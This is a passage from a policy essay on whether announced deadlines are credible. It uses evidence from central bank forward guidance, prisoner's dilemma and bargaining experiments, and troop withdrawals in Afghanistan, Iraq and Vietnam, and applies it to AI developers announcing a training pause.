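- The authoritarian governments that receive these threats don't think about foreign voters in the way that the theory requires.

During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, the British public and some of the cabinet were demanding firmness before Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, published his stern letters to France. A retreat would have hurt him politically even if he had never published them, so a historian could easily make the mistake of thinking that publication was what committed him to standing firm.

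Defenders of the theory reply that if audience costs are high, sensible leaders don't make empty threats, so the bluffs that historians can study come mostly from leaders who had little to lose. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* describes the observed cases as a biased sample for this reason. Survey experiments avoid the bias because the researcher decides which imaginary president backs down. Michael Tomz ran such experiments in 2007 and found substantial disapproval of empty threats, even after allowing for people's views on the policy itself.

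Snyder and Borghard accept that the bias exists but think the reply goes too far, because leaders do sometimes back down and researchers can study what happens to them afterwards. They also suspect that a survey makes a broken threat more prominent than the news would. In another experiment, the disapproval was much smaller when the president could point to new information.

Evidence from real cases is mixed. Wolf, a scholar of international relations, argues that audience costs helped bring down Ehud Olmert's government in Israel after it failed to carry out its threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But he notes that Americans largely approved when Barack Obama did not enforce his "red line" over Syria's chemical weapons.

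The dispute is about threats of force made during a crisis. Snyder and Borghard leave out promises and commitments that leaders make well in advance, which are closer to an announced pause. Vague threats let leaders avoid blame, but a date is specific, so people should notice more readily when a developer misses one. They may not mind, though. A developer's investors and customers, and many of its staff, may be better off if it keeps training, and on Snyder and Borghard's evidence an audience rarely punishes a broken promise when it likes the result.

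### What traders believed about interest rates

The best measurements of belief come from central banking, where traders bet on what a central bank will do and the prices of those bets show how likely they think it is. A central bank controls only a very short-term interest rate. Firms and households borrow for years, so the rate they pay depends on where lenders expect the short-term rate to go. A central bank's statements about the future path of that rate are called forward guidance.

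Guidance matters most when the short rate is near zero and can hardly go lower, as in the United States from December 2008. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, could still encourage spending by promising to keep the rate at zero for longer than it normally would. But once the economy recovered, the Fed would be in the same position as the developer on 1 June. The extra spending would already have happened, and the Fed would want to raise the rate to hold down inflation.

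*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) separates two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast that rates will probably stay low because the economy will probably stay weak. Odyssean guidance is a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovers. It is named after Odysseus, who was tied to the mast when he heard the Sirens. A central bank has only its reputation to hold it to such a promise.

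Promises and forecasts should affect people's expectations differently. If the Fed unexpectedly hints at higher rates and people think only its policy has changed, they should expect more unemployment and less inflation. In data from 1990 to 2007, professional forecasters tended to expect the reverse. They apparently concluded that the Fed knew something good about the economy, which means they treated its words at least partly as a forecast. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, attribute these reactions entirely to the forecast in the guidance. But they could not explain much of the movement in markets on announcement days, so promises may also have had an effect.

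Rivals could also read more than a date into an announced pause. If a developer says it will stop on 1 June, a rival may wonder whether the developer has found something dangerous in its models or whether its latest training run has gone badly.

On 9 August 2011, the Fed replaced a vague phrase, "an extended period", with a date. It now expected its rate to stay near zero at least through mid-2013. Swanson and Williams (2014), in *Measuring the Effect of the Zero Lower Bound*, report how expectations moved:

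| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' consensus on the wait for a first rise | 2 to 5 quarters | 7 quarters or more |
| Median bond dealer's forecast of the wait | 5 quarters | 9 quarters |
| Chance of a rate below 0.5% in five quarters' time, from option prices | about 30 to 70% over the previous year | about 85% |

Five quarters from August 2011 was November 2012, well before the announced date. Taken at face value, option prices therefore still implied a chance of about 15 per cent that the rate would be 0.5 per cent or more while the guidance was meant to apply. Nor did the announcement create all of the 85 per cent chance of a rate below that level, since traders had already thought a low rate fairly likely.

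Swanson and Williams also measured how strongly interest rates reacted to economic news. Normally, a surprisingly good jobs report pushes up the yield on two-year government bonds, because traders expect the Fed to raise its rate sooner. If they are sure that the Fed won't change its rate for two years, the report should have little effect on the yield. Two-year yields reacted almost as strongly as in the 1990s until late 2011, and then much less. Prices for rates five to eight quarters ahead kept reacting normally until January 2012, when the Fed moved its date to late 2014. Traders seem to have been sure of the Fed's rate until about the date it had announced.

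Swanson and Williams acknowledge that the method can't show whether traders believed a promise or expected a weak economy. The Fed had also moved the date back before mid-2013 arrived, and its rate was still near zero in 2014, so it never had to choose between keeping its promise and raising rates over worries about inflation.

Most of this evidence concerns what people expected, not what they did. The closest it comes to behaviour is the cost of company borrowing. Campbell, Evans and colleagues found that a one-percentage-point surprise in the interest rate expected a year ahead raised long-term corporate bond yields by about a third of a point, while a surprise in the current rate had no detectable effect. Outsiders have less reason to believe frontier developers than traders had to believe the Fed. The Fed sets its rate alone and in public, and traders could check years of its statements,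 whereas developers have few past pauses and outsiders can't see what they are training.

### When the date outlived the forecast

In December 2012, the Fed stopped using dates in its guidance, which by then had reached "at least through mid-2015", according to Kulish, Morley and Robinson. It said instead that the rate would stay near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent. Charles Evans, one of the economists behind the distinction between forecasts and promises, had proposed a similar rule in 2011, under which the Fed would keep its rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7 per cent or expected inflation rose above 3 per cent. The inflation condition would have let the Fed raise its rate before unemployment fell that far, on terms it had announced beforehand. The Fed dropped the specific unemployment figure from its statement in March 2014.

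In March 2020, Australia's central bank said that it would not raise its interest rate until it was confident that inflation would stay between 2 and 3 per cent. It later added a date to this condition. By October it didn't expect to raise the rate for at least three years, and in February 2021 it said that the conditions would not be met "until 2024 at the earliest". It backed the date by buying government bonds to hold down the yield on those with about three years to run.

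Inflation then rose much faster than the bank had forecast. The bank abandoned the bond target in November 2021, in what the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target* calls a "disorderly" exit, and raised its rate in May 2022, twenty months before 2024 began. Strictly speaking, it hadn't broken a promise, because 2024 was only its forecast of when the condition would hold. But many people had taken it as a promise, according to Banking Day's *RBA admits muddied rates messaging during pandemic*, and The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) describes public anger at fast-rising mortgage bills. The bank admitted "considerable reputational damage". This looks like an audience cost, but it is ambiguous in the same way as Fashoda, because borrowers would have disliked higher bills even if the bank had never mentioned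 a year.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concluded that the date had come to dominate how people understood the bank's guidance, and that the bank should have stressed the conditions more. The date and the bond target also made each other more credible, so withdrawing one would have damaged belief in the other. The bank now prefers general, short-term guidance and will sometimes give none, although it hasn't ruled out a stronger form in an emergency.

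The date may also have affected the bank's own judgement. Investor Daily's *Certain choices and judgements made RBA more likely to misjudge inflation* reports that an independent review suggested the bank may have been less open to early signs of inflation because a higher forecast might have forced it to change its guidance. A developer that has announced a release date could have a similar reason to search less thoroughly for faults in the model.

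Other central banks made shorter or more flexible commitments. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand promised in March 2020 to hold its rate for at least a year, then replaced that period with conditions. The Bank of Canada first expected to meet its condition in 2023, and in April 2021 it announced that it now expected to do so in the second half of 2022.

### Dates compared with conditions

A date is easy to check, but because it is fixed, even a reliable developer may break its word when circumstances change. Suppose a developer would lose 5 units of value by breaking its promise to pause, and 3 by pausing, or 12 if a rival releases a much better model in May. If the chance of such a release is one in ten, the developer will keep to its date nine times in ten.

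The developer could instead promise to stop on 1 June unless an independent panel finds that such a model has come out. It would stop in the same cases, but it would no longer have to break its word in the tenth. But if the developer judged whether the exception applied, it could claim the exception whenever it liked, and the promise would be worth little.

Much therefore depends on who measures the condition. The Fed doesn't produce the American unemployment figures, and anybody can look them up. The company that trained an unreleased model is usually the first to know its capabilities, and it also chooses many of the tests. Australia's central bank also changed its condition. At first the bank had to be confident that inflation would reach the target range, but from late 2020 inflation actually had to be there. The bank explained this partly in terms of wages, and many commentators concluded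 that it had a wage target.

A set date encourages people to rush, whereas a condition, such as having to stop when a model passes a dangerous threshold, gives developers a reason to delay the test or dispute what the result means. Laboratory experiments suggest that people also cooperate less when they are unsure where a threshold lies.

According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, academic research on balance favours conditions over dates for central banks, because conditions work better when something unexpected happens and cause fewer credibility problems. Dates can be more powerful in an emergency. Combining a date with a condition is risky, since the media and markets are likely to remember only the date. The case for a date is stronger for an AI pause than for interest rates, because outsiders can't easily check the condition for a pause. A near date, with an outside judge deciding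 any exception, would avoid the worst of the problems Australia had.

### A checklist for belief

These questions apply to any announced date, whoever sets it.

1. Is it a promise or a forecast? "We expect to stop in June" commits the developer to nothing, although people may later remember it as a promise.
2. Could an outsider tell on the day whether it had happened? "We will pause" is hard to check if nobody knows which activities count, or if nobody outside the company can see them.
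3. Will the announcer still want to do it when the date comes? If everything it hoped to gain arrives beforehand, as the rival's research did, it will be tempted to break its word.
4. What would it lose by backing out, and who would make it pay? Angry customers are a weak threat if they would rather have the new model.
5. How quickly could it reverse? A developer that has leased out its chips needs time and money to start again, but one that has only issued a press release can resume the same afternoon.
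6. Who can move the date or grant an exception? A promise is weaker if its maker can do so alone.
7. How much could change first? Three months leave less room for surprises than the three years that Australia's bank tried to cover.
8. Has the announcer kept its word when that was costly? The Fed's low rate in mid-2013 is poor evidence, because the Fed still wanted a low rate.
9. How sure does the audience need to be? Rushing before a date usually takes less confidence in it than waiting for it does.

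## Laboratory experiments with known end dates

In a laboratory, researchers can tell some people when a game will end, leave others guessing, and compare what they do. There is no such comparison group when a real developer announces a date. Laboratory players also have no reason to doubt the date they are given.

### A known last round and a roll of the dice

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) paid 390 undergraduates in Los Angeles to play the prisoner's dilemma against anonymous partners. In one version, each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 100, and the cooperator earned 10. In the other version, each player earned 75 points if both cooperated and 45 if both defected. Players received a dollar for every 200 points.

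In half of the sessions, everybody knew that a game would last one, two or four rounds. In the others, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. With a three-in-four chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average, so players starting it could expect as many rounds as those in the fixed four-round game. Once players had some practice, they cooperated at these rates:

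| Round | Known end after four rounds | Three-in-four chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

Players cooperated roughly as rarely in the last of four rounds as in single-round games, where about 10 per cent cooperated. The known end also reduced first-round cooperation by 11 percentage points, which is an anticipation effect. A third of players still cooperated in that round, although backward induction predicts that nobody would.

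As players gained experience in the fixed games, their average cooperation fell from 32 to 21 per cent over ten four-round games. It did not decline in this way when the die decided the ending. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. Their answers were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a known end, so players seem to look ahead.

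These results suggest that the two developers exchanging monthly safety warnings until 1 June would send fewer of them well before May, and that leaving the end open would help. But an open end isn't enough by itself, because when the chance of another round was one in two, both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds if the payoffs made lasting cooperation rational, and in only 3 per cent if they didn't.

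### How defection moves earlier

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gave players more time to learn. They had 212 students in New York play 20 or 30 games each, with a new random partner for every game. Each player earned 51 points in a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22 in an "easy" version, and 87 and 5 in a "difficult" version. Each student played only one version, in games of either four or eight rounds.

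In an easy eight-round game, Ana might plan to cooperate until her partner defects, while Ben plans to do the same but defect in round 8 whatever happens. They would each earn 51 points in each of rounds 1 to 7. In round 8, Ben would earn 63 and Ana 22, bringing their totals to 420 and 379.

In her next game, Ana expects her partner to defect in round 8, as Ben did. If she also waits until round 8, she will earn 396. If she defects in round 7, she will earn 63 in that round and 39 in the last, for a total of 408. The partner she defects against in round 7 may then decide to defect in round 6 of his next game.

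If Ana is wrong about her new partner and he would have cooperated to the end, she loses 12 points by defecting in round 7 instead of round 8. She gains the same amount if she is right, so she should defect early only if she thinks he is more than 50 per cent likely to defect in round 8. In the difficult version, she gains 36 points if she is right and still loses only 12 if she is wrong, so the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Less suspicion is therefore needed to start the unravelling when a player can win more by defecting first.

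The students' behaviour moved slowly in this direction. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Between the first game and the thirtieth, cooperation fell from 26 to 9 per cent in round 8 but rose from 57 to 88 per cent in round 1.

Embrey and colleagues explain this by two kinds of learning. Beginners often switched between cooperating and defecting. With practice, more of them followed a simple plan of cooperating until a chosen round, or until the partner defected, and then defecting for the rest of the game. In the easy eight-round game, the share of players whose choices fitted such a plan rose from 57 to 89 per cent. Adopting a plan made players cooperate more in the early rounds, but they also gradually chose an earlier round in which to stop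 cooperating.

This helps to explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree. Selten and Stoecker (1986) had people play 25 games of ten rounds and found that the average round in which they intended to defect moved earlier, from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. Andreoni and Miller (1993) also used ten-round games, but the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5 to round 5.5 over twenty games. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the data from Andreoni and Miller and four other experiments and found that people in all five had learned to follow such plans.

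### Why a longer countdown helps

People cooperate more in longer games. This may be because they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds, in which case a company with good analysts would not cooperate for long. Another possible explanation is that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable. Embrey and colleagues tested these two explanations against each other.

They worked out how confident a player must be of having a cooperative partner before it is worth cooperating in round 1. In the easy eight-round game, cooperating throughout with a partner who does the same earns 408 points, while defecting from the start earns 336, a difference of 72. If the partner always defects, a player who cooperates in round 1 loses 17 points. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of a cooperative partner, $p$, makes $72p$ greater than $17(1-p)$, which means a chance of more than 19 per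 cent. In general, the confidence needed is

$$p^* = \frac{\ell}{(H-1)+\ell-g}$$

where $H$ is the number of rounds, $g$ is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and $\ell$ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are measured in units of 12 points, the amount by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection in one round. In the easy version $g$ is 1 and $\ell$ is 1.42, and in the difficult version they are 3 and 2.83.

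| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 16 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 20% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 57% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game would require the same confidence in the other player. The difference in first-round cooperation was not statistically significant, although the longer game required players to reason back through twice as many rounds. A longer countdown therefore mainly gives players more to lose by defecting at once. Two developers could get a similar benefit by making each month's exchange of warnings more useful.

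The researchers also fitted a model of learning to each student's choices and simulated up to 1,000 games. First-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game could stay above 80 per cent even after many games, though it was still falling slowly. In the other three games, it quickly dropped below 10 per cent.

Embrey and colleagues describe a longer experiment by Mao and colleagues (2017), in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games online over twenty weekdays. Players defected earlier as they gained experience, but the level of cooperation had mostly settled by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of players never defected before their partner did, even when this cost them a good deal.

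In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, a slight chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player can lead selfish players to cooperate. Andreoni and Miller tested this by sometimes replacing the partner with a computer that played tit-for-tat. People cooperated most when they had a 50 per cent chance of facing the computer. They cooperated significantly less when the chance was one in a thousand, which suggests that the chance has to be more than remote to have the effect the theory predicts.

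### Agreements at the last minute

In bargaining experiments with a fixed deadline, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that agreements bunched just before time ran out. This pattern changed less than other features of the outcome when the experimenters varied the set-up.

Agreements also cluster just before deadlines outside the laboratory, where much more is at stake. *Optimism deadline effect and stochastic deadlines* cites the "eleventh-hour agreements" between unions and employers. In one sample of court cases, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

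The paper attributes the delay to optimism. Suppose two developers must agree by 1 June how to divide 100 hours on a shared computer, or both lose the time. Whoever makes the last offer can claim almost all the hours, because the other must accept or get nothing. If each developer thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of making the last offer, each expects about 70 hours from waiting. No early division can give them both 70, so they wait until it is clear who will make the last offer.

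In this theory, the delay disappears if the deadline is random and the two sides can make offers very frequently. Rejecting an offer then carries only a small risk that time will run out before the next one, so making any single offer gives a side little power, and the two sides have less to be optimistic about.

*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports that people more often failed to agree when they had less time, although their opening proposals and concessions were similar whatever the time pressure. The increase in failures was greatest among pairs whose opening proposals were furthest apart. Equal splits were also less likely when people had less time.

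When time was short, a larger share of the pairs that agreed did so at the last moment. This effect disappeared once the researchers included the pairs that failed to agree. Suppose that 90 of 100 pairs agree when they have plenty of time and 72 of 100 agree when time is short, with 36 agreeing at the last moment in each case. The share of agreements that come late rises from 40 to 50 per cent, but only because fewer pairs agree early.

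Bargainers often fail to agree even when both sides would gain from a deal. *Bargaining and Deadlines*, the registered plan for an experiment with 384 people, reports that this happened in about 25 per cent of such cases in a similar earlier experiment. The new experiment varies whether bargainers have private information and whether delay costs them anything, which could help separate the possible reasons for holding out.

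If developers were negotiating the terms of a joint stop due to start on 1 June, a lack of agreement in April would therefore be little evidence that the talks would fail. But a deal struck on 31 May would leave no time to hire inspectors or to settle which training runs it covered. The developers could set an earlier deadline for the talks, such as 1 May, and use the remaining month to put the deal into practice. That would work only if they believed the talks would end on 1 May. Otherwise, they would hold out until 31 May.

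### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In climate negotiations, countries may not know how much they must cut emissions to avoid a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this problem in an experiment where group members could contribute money towards a common target, and everyone suffered a loss if the group fell short. Groups usually reached the target when they knew what it was, but usually missed it when they knew only the range in which it lay.

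An invented example shows why the uncertainty is so harmful. Five developers can each give up as many as 10 units of planned training, and each unit is worth 1 to the developer that gives it up. If together they give up at least 30 units, they avoid an accident in which each would lose 12. When all five know this, each can give up 6. A developer that then gave up less would save at most 6 but lose 12 in the accident.

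Now suppose the developers know only that the threshold lies between 20 and 40, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit of restraint reduces the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. This lowers a developer's expected loss by 0.6 units, but the developer gives up 1 unit to provide it, so each does best by giving up nothing. If all five had given up 8 units, they would have ruled out the accident and each would have lost 8 units instead of 12.

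The developers don't need to know the threshold exactly. If better research narrowed the range to between 25 and 35, an extra unit would reduce the risk by one-tenth and be worth 1.2. Each developer would then be willing to give up 7 units if it expected the others to do the same.

A condition-based commitment can suffer from this problem if developers don't know how capable their models can get before they become dangerous. Shared capability limits, which OpenAI has proposed, would give them a definite stopping point. A written limit, such as a score on an agreed test, can be exact even if the dangerous level is uncertain, so each developer can see whether the others have kept to it. But they may still disagree about whether the limit is too strict, and a developer that thinks models become dangerous only at a much higher level has a reason to break it.

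Dal Bó's players cooperated more when they didn't know which round would be the last, because defecting in any round could lose them future cooperation. Not knowing how much restraint is needed makes cooperation harder, since each developer can hope that its own share won't be needed. An agreement could therefore leave its end date open while stating exactly what its members must do in the meantime.

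### From students to companies and states

Dal Bó's players earned $18.94 on average. In the version where mutual defection paid 35 points, a player whose partner defected lost 12.5 cents by cooperating. Larger stakes needn't change behaviour if they multiply every payoff equally, because players need the same confidence that their partner will cooperate. But a developer or government that expects the first powerful AI to bring a decisive advantage has far more to gain by defecting than by cooperating for a few more months, so the game in which cooperation is harder to sustain is a better guide to its behaviour.

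Players also couldn't use the time before the last round to strengthen their position, as a developer could by buying chips. These experiments therefore measure how a known end affects cooperation, but they can't show how much anyone would rush or prepare, or how people react to a date they doubt but don't dismiss.

Nobody has much practice with pauses in frontier AI, so beginners' behaviour may be more relevant than experienced players'. In the first easy eight-round game, 26 per cent of players still cooperated in the last round. However, companies and governments usually make such decisions in groups. In Kagel and McGee (2016), teams of two discussed each choice. They defected earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unravelled faster.

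Dal Bó made sure that partners never met again after a game, but developers would still deal with each other after 1 June. A developer that withheld a warning in May might receive none in July, so cooperation should decline less at the end of a real agreement than in the last round of a game.

The students saw their partner's choice after every round, but a developer may not find out about a withheld warning for months, if at all. Friedman and Oprea (2012) found that players cooperated far more when they could respond to each other almost instantly. Slow detection could therefore cancel much of the benefit of a continuing relationship.

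## Troop withdrawal dates in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

Unlike players in a laboratory game, insurgents who hear when a foreign army will leave can use the time to get stronger, but they have to judge whether it will really go. American officials have worried since the Vietnam War that announcing a withdrawal date lets the enemy wait for the troops to leave. The most detailed evidence comes from Afghanistan.

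### Handing over Afghanistan district by district

In November 2009, Afghan president Hamid Karzai said he wanted Afghan forces to take over the country's security from NATO by the end of 2014. A joint board of Afghan and NATO officials recommended districts that were ready, and in March 2011 Karzai announced the first of five groups, or tranches. In each district, NATO troops moved from leading operations to supporting them, usually over three to twelve months. Most of the troops left later, when their bases closed.

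In *Security Transitions* (2021), Fetzer, Souza and colleagues estimated how each step affected violence in 377 districts. They used declassified military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks between 2008 and 2014, and a NATO survey of about 370,000 Afghans between 2008 and 2016, with questions on whether security had improved and who controlled the area. The survey is a useful check on the military records, because troops who patrol less may also record fewer attacks.

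Fetzer and colleagues studied the handovers using difference-in-differences, comparing districts where Afghan forces already led security with those where NATO still did. The board's official criteria for choosing districts included the strength of the Afghan forces and the level of security, but its assessments remain secret, and Karzai reportedly added districts it hadn't recommended, to balance ethnic groups and regions. These choices would distort the results if violence had already been falling faster in the districts handed over first, but the researchers found no such trend before the handovers.

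The base closures were harder to study because commanders had considerable choice about the order. NATO closed, demolished or handed over nearly 800 of its roughly 825 bases. A simple comparison shows no change in violence when bases closed, but it would hide any harm from leaving if commanders began where they expected the least trouble.

Fetzer and colleagues got round this by using the withdrawal's logistics. Heavy equipment had to leave on large cargo planes, which could use only ten airports, so bases far from those hubs tended to close first. When NATO gave up a base at Torkham, on the border with Pakistan, it sent most of the equipment 73 kilometres inland to Jalalabad, then another 185 kilometres to Bagram, and flew it out from there. A district's distance from a hub therefore helps to predict when its troops left, for reasons unrelated to how well the local war was going.

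This method works only if distance from a hub affected violence after 2011 solely through the closures. The Taliban might, for example, have been moving from remote areas towards towns anyway. To allow for this, the researchers controlled for each district's distance from any airport and from the provincial border.

| Measure | After the local handover | After the last base closed |
|---|---|---|
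| Incidents with casualties | 9% fewer | 95% more |
| Close-range attacks | 6% fewer | 77% more |
| Explosions of improvised bombs | 8% fewer | 117% more |
| Residents who said security had improved | up 2.7 points | down 17.7 points |
| Residents who said the Taliban had grown weaker | up 2.5 points | down 20.5 points |

The percentages for attacks are approximate, because the published estimates use the logarithm of the number of incidents plus one. The fall after the handover is small, and the rise after the bases closed is large but uncertain. For incidents with casualties, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 6 to about 256 per cent. The dates of departure are also rough, because the researchers could locate only 170 of the 338 main bases on their list.

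In surveys, residents were about as likely after a handover as before it to say that the Taliban controlled their area. The Taliban seem to have attacked less without losing territory.

### Looking weak so that the enemy will leave

Fetzer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the Taliban lie low. NATO doesn't know whether the local Taliban are strong or weak compared with the Afghan army. It hands over the lead, watches how much violence follows, and then decides whether to stay or go. A weak Taliban gains nothing by attacking. A strong one gains 1 by attacking in the first period and $\chi$ in the second, where $\chi$ is greater than 1 because the Taliban care more about the years after the handover. If NATO stays, the Taliban don't benefit from attacking in the second period. NATO loses 1 if it leaves and the Taliban then attack, and staying costs it $c\mu$, where $\mu$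 is the size of its force and $c$ is the cost per unit.

Suppose NATO thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Taliban are strong, it would lose 0.5 by staying, and $\chi$ is 3. If the first period is quiet, NATO learns nothing and leaves, because its expected loss from leaving is only 0.3. If the Taliban attack in the first period, NATO knows that they are strong and stays, because it would now lose 1 by leaving. If the Taliban are strong, they would therefore gain 1 in total by attacking in the first period and 3 by waiting until NATO has left, so they keep quiet.

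If $\sigma$ is the probability that the Taliban are weak, this equilibrium requires

$$1-\sigma < c\mu < 1$$

The left-hand side means that NATO must be hopeful enough to leave after a quiet spell, and the right-hand side means that it would stay if it knew the Taliban were strong. If staying reduced NATO's payoff by 1.2 instead of 0.5, NATO would leave whatever happened, and a strong Taliban would attack in both periods.

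The model works only if NATO's departure was in some doubt, but the politicians who sent the troops repeatedly called the handover "irreversible". Fetzer and colleagues suggest that NATO might have been bound to leave but still able to decide how much to invest in the Afghan army first, in which case looking weak would still have helped the Taliban. A simpler possibility is that the Taliban were saving their fighters until the stronger opponent had gone, without trying to fool anybody. Both explanations predict a quiet period followed by a surge in attacks, so the attack records aren't enough to tell them apart.

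NATO governments saw the quiet as good news. In a July 2013 document, the Pentagon noted that Afghan forces had performed effectively and had lost no major bases or district centres.

An AI company that wants a competitor to pause could use the same tactic. If the competitor will stop only when its lead looks safe, the company could keep its best model private until the competitor has stopped training. Holding the model back would lose the company sales, but outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a change in the number of roadside bombs.

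### Other reasons for the quiet

Fetzer and colleagues considered several rival explanations. One is that the Taliban found it harder to recruit once there were fewer foreign soldiers to fight. Another is that Afghan troops were better at keeping order, perhaps because they knew the people they were policing. Either could explain why violence fell after the handover, but not why it rose when the bases closed.

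The strongest rival explanation is that Afghan troops did well while they led operations with NATO aircraft, medics and advice, and then badly once that help stopped. This would explain both halves of the pattern, so the researchers looked for direct signs of it. NATO didn't respond to attacks with more air support or medical evacuations after a handover than before it, and bomb clearance didn't improve. Residents didn't report better behaviour by Afghan soldiers or more confidence that the army would beat the Taliban. American development money didn't flow to the districts that had just been handed over to Afghan forces.

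NATO may also have given the Afghan army a large stock of weapons that later ran out. An earlier theory of rebel tactics predicts that insurgents facing a suddenly stronger army will switch from close combat to roadside bombs, but both kinds of attack fell.

These tests make the alternatives less likely, but they don't rule out a combination of them. Fewer foreign patrols could have left the Taliban with fewer targets in 2012, and supply shortages could have made the Afghan army easier to attack in 2014. The evidence that the Taliban lay low comes from the pattern of attacks and the weakness of other explanations, not from orders by Taliban commanders.

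Fetzer and colleagues see the same sequence in the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Geneva Accords of 1988 brought a published timetable and a temporary ceasefire, and attacks declined. After the last Soviet troops left in 1989, the rebels abandoned the ceasefire and openly attacked the government. Those rebel groups and the modern Taliban had largely separate memberships, so this probably wasn't just one organisation repeating an old plan. The crisis that opened the way for the Taliban began about three years later, when Soviet economic aid stopped and the government couldn't pay salaries.

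### A date that every district shared

Fetzer and colleagues measured the extra effect of a district's own turn to be handed over. Their study can't show what the Taliban did when they first heard about the 2014 date. If the Taliban cut attacks everywhere at once, a comparison between districts would miss it, just as a comparison of two states misses a reaction by doctors in both.

Even that was only partly a response to an announcement. NATO troops began to step back once a district's turn came, so its residents and the local Taliban were reacting both to the announced withdrawal and to what they could see the troops doing.

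National figures give a rougher idea of how insurgents responded to a deadline. In December 2009, President Barack Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and start withdrawing American forces in July 2011. Pentagon figures that Miller (2020) quotes in *Withdrawal Deadlines In War* show insurgent attacks rising by 94 per cent in 2010, then falling from May 2011 through 2012. The Taliban clearly didn't reduce their attacks as soon as the date was announced. But the extra troops had moved into Taliban areas during 2010, which would have increased the fighting anyway. The later decline came soon after the first handovers began, and also after the extra troops had had time to make a difference. Miller attributes the decline to the troops.

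### Whether talk of leaving raised attacks in Iraq

Insurgents may also fight harder when they think a foreign army is close to giving up. Radha Iyengar and Jonathan Monten looked for this "emboldenment" effect in Iraq, using data from mid-2003 to late 2007, according to CBS News. They compared provinces with more and less access to international news after bursts of public statements critical of the war. Insurgents in provinces with more access were more likely to hear such statements soon after they were made. Marginal Revolution's *Department of unpalatable results* (2008) describes a version of the paper in which attacks rose by 5 to 10 per cent after such a burst. Iyengar and Monten concluded that insurgents respond rationally to the probability of an American withdrawal.

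This evidence has several possible weaknesses. Politicians tend to criticise a war after a bad week, and violence may spread differently in well-connected provinces, which are probably more urban. Insurgents may also have brought forward attacks they had planned for later, in which case the total wouldn't change. And unlike a deadline, a critical speech makes withdrawal a little more likely without setting a date.

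Expecting withdrawal seems to have raised attacks in Iraq and lowered them in Afghanistan. Both responses could make sense for insurgents who want the troops out. If the foreign government hasn't decided to leave and its voters are tired of casualties, each attack adds to the pressure to go, so insurgents should attack. Once it has a plan to leave and only needs to believe that its allies can cope, attacks give it a reason to delay, so insurgents should hold back.

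An AI developer's competitors face a similar choice. Before the developer commits to a pause, they might stress the danger of its models to push it into pausing. Once it has named a date, they might do better to avoid giving it a reason to reconsider.

### A secret date, a negotiated date and a public one

Miller, who worked on Afghanistan at the White House, compares American withdrawals from three wars. President Richard Nixon said in November 1969 that he had a timetable for bringing home all combat ground troops from Vietnam but wouldn't disclose it. His adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that publishing one would have removed North Vietnam's last reason to negotiate, and that it would "simply outwait us". By the spring of 1971, Nixon had privately decided to get the troops out around the presidential election of November 1972. He preferred to offer a ceasefire from July 1972 instead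 of September so that it wouldn't look like an election move.

The secrecy can't have hidden much, because Nixon announced nine separate troop withdrawals in 1971 and 1972, and Kissinger told South Vietnam's president that the American election would force some drastic steps. North Vietnam launched a major offensive in the spring of 1972, before the last American soldiers had left. South Vietnam's army could still call on American aircraft and just managed to hold. In 1975 it had no such help, and South Vietnam lost the war.

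President George W. Bush wanted troop levels in Iraq to depend on security, but Iraqi leaders refused to sign an agreement on American forces unless it set a withdrawal date. The Americans offered 2015 and Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki suggested 2010. In November 2008 they settled on the end of 2011.

Many of the people planning for that date didn't expect it to hold. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, thought as many as 40,000 troops might stay on, and many officers, even very senior ones, believed somebody would change the plan at the last minute. Elections in both countries made the subject awkward, so Obama didn't raise it with Maliki until June 2011. The talks soon failed, largely over whether American soldiers would have immunity from Iraqi law. The troops left on time, although the chief of Iraq's general staff thought his forces wouldn't be able to manage alone until 2020.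 By June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State had taken Mosul, and American forces returned to the fight that year.

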